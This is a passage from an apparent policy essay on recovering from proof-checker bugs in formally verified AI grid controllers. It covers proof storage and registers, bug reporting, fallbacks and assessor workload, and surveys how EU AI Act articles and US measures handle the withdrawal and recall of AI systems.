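Rechecking within hours is possible only if the authority has kept the proofs. It should store each one in the fully spelled-out form that independent checkers read, since the original source text may not run on later versions of the proof assistant. If each certificate's proof took up 5.9 gigabytes, as Mathlib does, 200 certificates would need about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one disk. Neural-network proofs a thousand times larger would need a data centre, and the authority might be tempted to keep only a record that the checker once accepted them. That would save storage, but the proofs would all have to be found again after every checker bug.

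Each stored proof needs a record of the exact versions of the specification, world model, checker and supporting libraries it depends on. Recording only "Lean 4" is too vague, because Lean releases have differed in which arithmetic library they included. A fingerprint of each file, calculated from its contents, lets anyone confirm later that the deployed network is the one the proof covers.

The authority also needs a register that lists, for each component, every certificate that relies on it and a contact at each operator. The register is useful only if operators keep it up to date.

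People who find bugs need a private way to report them and a reason to use it. The finder may be a student or an AI company testing a new model, and either could just as easily post the proof of False online. The authority could pay rewards and promise not to prosecute honest finders. It should acknowledge reports quickly, since a finder who hears nothing for weeks is likely to publish.

Every controller needs a fallback mode, much as Estonia's identity cards had a second cryptographic method. The operator should have tested the fallback, preferably at the same time as neighbouring operators tested theirs, because a backup controller that has not been used since installation gives much less reassurance.

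Assessors are probably the most expensive item. If each new proof takes two weeks of an assessor's time, mainly to examine what the proof assumes, 200 controllers need 400 weeks of work. Increasing the number of assessors from ten to 40 would cut the time from 40 weeks to ten. An authority could employ the additional 30 on routine audits, since nobody will pay them to wait for a rare emergency, and train assessors from other industries as a reserve. AI systems can speed up the search for proofs, but renewals will still have to wait for assessors if people must judge the assumptions.

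An authority could test these arrangements once a year by simulating a checker failure and trying to restore every certificate. The exercise would show which proofs are missing and which operators don't respond.

### What AI law offers

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on withdrawing AI systems, but they cover breaches of the Act, which does not require safety proofs. According to *Article 20* in the European Commission's online text, a provider with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the distributors and users concerned. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities.

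This duty does not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026 along with the other main duties for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as critical infrastructure, which would include the grid controllers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

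The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exempts high-risk systems already on the market before those dates until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Retraining a controller to meet a corrected specification might count as a significant change. An operator who repairs a fault could then face the full set of duties, while one who leaves it alone would not, which would discourage repairs.

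Since 2 August 2026, national authorities have had their own powers under the EU AI Act, set out in *Article 79* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If an authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the Act, it must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can take the system off its national market. After a report of a serious incident, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to *CHAPTER IX* from the law firm Hannes Snellman. Until December 2027, however, the Act sets few requirements that a grid controller could breach.

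One provision of *Article 79* comes close to dealing with common-mode failure. An authority that restricts a system must tell other countries whether the cause was a shortcoming in a harmonised standard, a technical standard that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. Such a shortcoming resembles a flaw in a shared specification. But the authority still evaluates systems individually, and each company has to correct only its own. If 200 companies had relied on the same faulty standard, the article would not require all their systems to be withdrawn together.

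The Act also has rules for certificates issued by notified bodies, the organisations that countries designate to assess AI systems. Under *Article 44* in the European Commission's text, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for stand-alone systems. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. The grid controllers would probably have no such certificate, because biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone systems that notified bodies assess, according to EUR-Lex's text. A grid controller's provider would assess the controller's compliance itself.

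The nearest legal equivalent to a faulty checker is a notified body that loses its designation, because the loss casts doubt on every certificate the body has issued. Under *Article 36* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which has applied since 2 August 2025, the notified body must inform the providers concerned within 10 days. The national authority must examine the effect on certificates, report within three months and have any wrongly issued ones suspended or withdrawn. The other certificates stay valid for nine months if the authority where the provider is based confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. That authority can extend this period by up to a year in total.

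A rule for proof checkers could make the same distinction between certificates that were wrong and certificates that only came from a discredited source. Nine months would be longer than necessary for rechecking proofs but reasonable for finding new ones. The condition about risk would be hard to apply. If the only evidence that a controller was safe was a proof from the faulty checker, the authority could hardly confirm that there was no risk, and would need a standard that allowed a small one.

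If a country fails to act against an unfit notified body, the Commission can withdraw the designation itself, according to the Act's text on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Article 45*, on the same site, requires notified bodies to tell one another which certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. An authority for proof certificates would need the same exchange of information, preferably including which component was at fault.

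The developers of a checker may have no duty to help. The EU AI Act requires companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and assistance they will give its provider. It exempts free and open-source tools, apart from general-purpose AI models. Lean and Rocq are free and open-source, so their developers would be exempt even if a proof checker counted as such a tool. The exemption makes sense, because legal duties might drive volunteers away. An authority that relied on their work could pay for its own support team.

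Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's text, the Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot. Cooley notes that enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but according to the text on EUR-Lex, national authorities remain responsible for critical infrastructure. None of these European provisions provides for recalling a proof checker.

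American measures focus on AI companies and their most advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government spend up to a month before release examining these models for national-security risks, but Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary for developers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

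The three main bills in Congress, which Hashim and colleagues describe, would go further by creating a regulator that could block dangerous models. None of the measures in these accounts provides a way to recall a proof checker. The regulator could act against a controller it already knew to be dangerous, but it would have no register for finding the other 199 controllers with the same faulty component.
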